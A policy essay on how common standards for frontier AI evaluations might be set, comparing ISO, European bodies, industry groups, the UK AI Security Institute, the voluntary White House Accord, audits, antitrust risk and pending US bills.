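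AISI's main concern is that risks now appear while a lab is still developing a model. A common test of finished models would miss some of these risks, including the kind that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Much of AISI's programme may therefore concern how labs control their development work. But AISI has tested models from rival labs, which makes it a strong candidate to write rules for evaluations.

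Britain has already taken one AI document from voluntary code to European standard. The government published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. ETSI, another European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that spring and then into a draft standard, EN 304 223. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that follows AI standards, reported that the approval process would finish in December 2025. That is about 11 months after the code and about 19 months after the government's first consultation in May 2024, both well below ISO's typical three years.

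According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the accompanying document on how to assess whether a company complies with the standard was still in development. Labs could likewise agree on what a frontier standard should require of them before anyone agrees on how to check it.

AISI also has little power to make labs follow its advice. It says it doesn't want to mandate requirements, and it couldn't anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A lab that disliked a format AISI proposed could refuse it and also stop giving the institute early access.

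A committee of MPs wants to change that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. For example, the rules lack statutory powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and defined risk thresholds. The committee thinks the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI's experts could then work out how to measure a threshold without choosing it themselves. But most leading developers are based in the United States or China, so a British law could only partly reach them.

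Institutes could get around that limit by working together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three possible groups: the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, a group that also includes China, and one open to every country. The first could probably write a standard fastest, since many of its members already test models together. But Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks, so a standard that Chinese labs ignore would leave out some of the models that most need testing.

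### The White House Accord

The American government got promises from six companies much more quickly. In early July 2026 it was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

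The Accord has four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding", and it leaves room for legislation later. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

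The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
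| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

These common promises don't amount to a common standard. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could meet the January date with six different documents. None of the five commitments requires the companies to publish them. The standards cover technical controls, such as limits on what a model can do inside the company, and include no shared tests or list of facts to report. The companies also didn't agree on when the auditors must finish their work.

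The government may add some of the missing detail. The task force that oversees the Accord adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to do its work. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Frontier evaluations cover the same areas, so the report would be a natural place to propose common thresholds. But the companies' minimum standards are due nearly two weeks before the task force's deadline.

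Even some opponents of regulation think the Accord is incomplete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

| Route | Who decides | Who can see drafts | What is enforced | Does it cover frontier evaluations? |
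|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | Committee members, and often the public at the enquiry stage | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | NIST's outline covers terms and general methods, but no specific tests |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Much the same as in SC 42 | The AI Act's rules for sensitive uses, which the standards help companies meet | No |
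| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members and those they consult | Nothing | Yes, as advice |
| Appia Foundation | Members | Contributors, who join as members; finished specifications will be public | Nothing directly, though customers could require an assessment | It plans criteria for testing models, but has announced none for dangerous abilities |
| AISI's programme | AISI, working with labs and governments | AISI and its partners | Nothing | Possibly, beside practices for safe development |
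| White House Accord | Each company, for its own standards | No public right to see them | Nothing | No, mainly internal controls and audits |

SC 42 is the only route here with formal worldwide membership and is among the slowest. The Accord includes most of the leading American labs but has little common content. None of the routes can yet make a frontier lab run a particular test or complete a particular report, so for now labs will adopt a common format only if they want to or if a customer or government insists.

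### Capture by large firms

Large firms can shape a standard by supplying most of the people who work on it. A university group or charity can rarely pay someone to attend meetings for three years. OpenAI lists nine standards efforts that it takes part in or helped to found, including SC 42, NIST's AI consortium, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia. Few independent critics could follow all nine, so a proposal that fails in one group may meet less opposition in another.

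Companies have manipulated standards votes before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to help keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American fire code. The recruits joined the association that wrote the code and attended its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. After the plastic conduit makers had spent years in court, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the largest steel conduit producer could be liable under antitrust law.

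National voting makes it much harder to pack a meeting like that, although company experts can still write most of the text before any country votes. The labs should still take part, because they know far more than outsiders about how their models behave and which elicitation methods work. The standards body should limit their influence by letting them propose text but giving them a minority of the votes, publishing the drafts and comments as NIST does, and paying independent experts to attend.

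Appia partly meets the first condition, since only three of its 13 initial members are large developers of frontier models. The others have interests too. Nemko sells testing and certification, and Armilla AI works in AI insurance, so both could gain from more assessments even if those assessments don't make models safer. A mix of interests is still better than having members who all share the same ones.

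### Audits without an agreed standard

The Accord requires each company to hire an auditor by the end of December but doesn't require minimum standards until a month later, so the auditor may have no minimum standards to compare the company with in the meantime. Each company will also write its own standards, so a lab with a low standard could pass its audit while a lab with a more ambitious one failed.

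Financial auditing began in a similar way. From 1933, American law required companies that sold securities to the public to have their accounts audited, but the accounting profession's first committee for setting common rules did not start publishing them until 1939. Until then, auditors had to work with varied practices. Their work was still useful, and it helped show which practices needed a common rule.

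AI auditors could begin with checks that don't require an agreed standard of safety, such as whether a lab ran the tests it promised, whether its records support the scores it published, and whether staff told the board about bad results. A lab's own staff could do some of this first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how companies might set up an internal audit team. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outsiders can go further and judge whether the evidence supports a report's conclusion, if they have enough access.

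Such audits would show whether each lab kept its commitments, but not which lab was safer. Auditors could make their findings easier to compare by reporting the same few facts about every company, including what the company let them see. The six companies could agree on which facts to report before the first audits finish, since this would take far less time than agreeing on common controls.

### How to avoid freezing a weak test

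A formal standard can keep a poor test in use after its flaws are widely known, especially if a law names that test. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which would be far too slow for a test of hacking ability, because the leading models can outgrow such a test within months.

ISO can leave a standard unchanged while an agency updates a list that goes with it. ISO 4217 defines the form of currency codes, such as EUR and JPY, and a maintenance agency adds and removes currencies as countries change them, so no committee has to rewrite the standard when a country adopts the euro. A standard for evaluations could similarly specify how to choose tasks, how many attempts to allow and what to report. An agency run by government testing institutes could update the list of tasks, replacing those that had become too easy or had leaked into training data.

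Choosing a test is much harder than recording a new currency, so the agency would need real expertise and some protection from the labs' lobbying. It would also have to keep a few old tasks in each new set so that this year's models could be compared with last year's. This arrangement still answers much of the objection. It works best if laws refer to the standard and its current list rather than to a particular test or score.

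### The antitrust risk

Rival companies can get into legal trouble for agreeing on anything, even if they mean well. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

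The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. An agreement to delay products reduces what customers can buy, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI's abilities could raise this problem if labs adopted it without a government's involvement. An agreement to state token limits and refusal rates gives customers more information and leaves each lab free to release what it likes. A common test falls in between, since it could become anticompetitive if large labs designed it so that a small rival would fail it or could not afford to take it.

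American law already gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust lawsuits. Under a 2004 act, courts weigh the benefits of their standards against any harm to competition, and bodies that notify the authorities don't have to pay triple damages. But the act doesn't protect the companies that take part in these bodies, so a lab could still face a lawsuit over what its staff did there.

The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a Chamber question in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for a common reporting format. It could confirm that labs may discuss test methods and incidents, and warn them not to discuss prices, customers or release dates. Labs that want to agree on when to stop would face much less antitrust risk if a government set the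 limit.

### What the American bills would require

The three main proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. They would not override stronger state laws, so a lab might still have to report in several forms.

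Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would have to decide what evidence is good enough. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, making developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others, and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow.

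Any of them could give labs a much stronger reason to use common evaluations than the current voluntary routes do, but a law would still take time to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, about when an SC 42 project approved the same day would finish on ISO's shortest schedule. The regulator would probably have to start with tests and reporting forms that labs and government institutes were already using.
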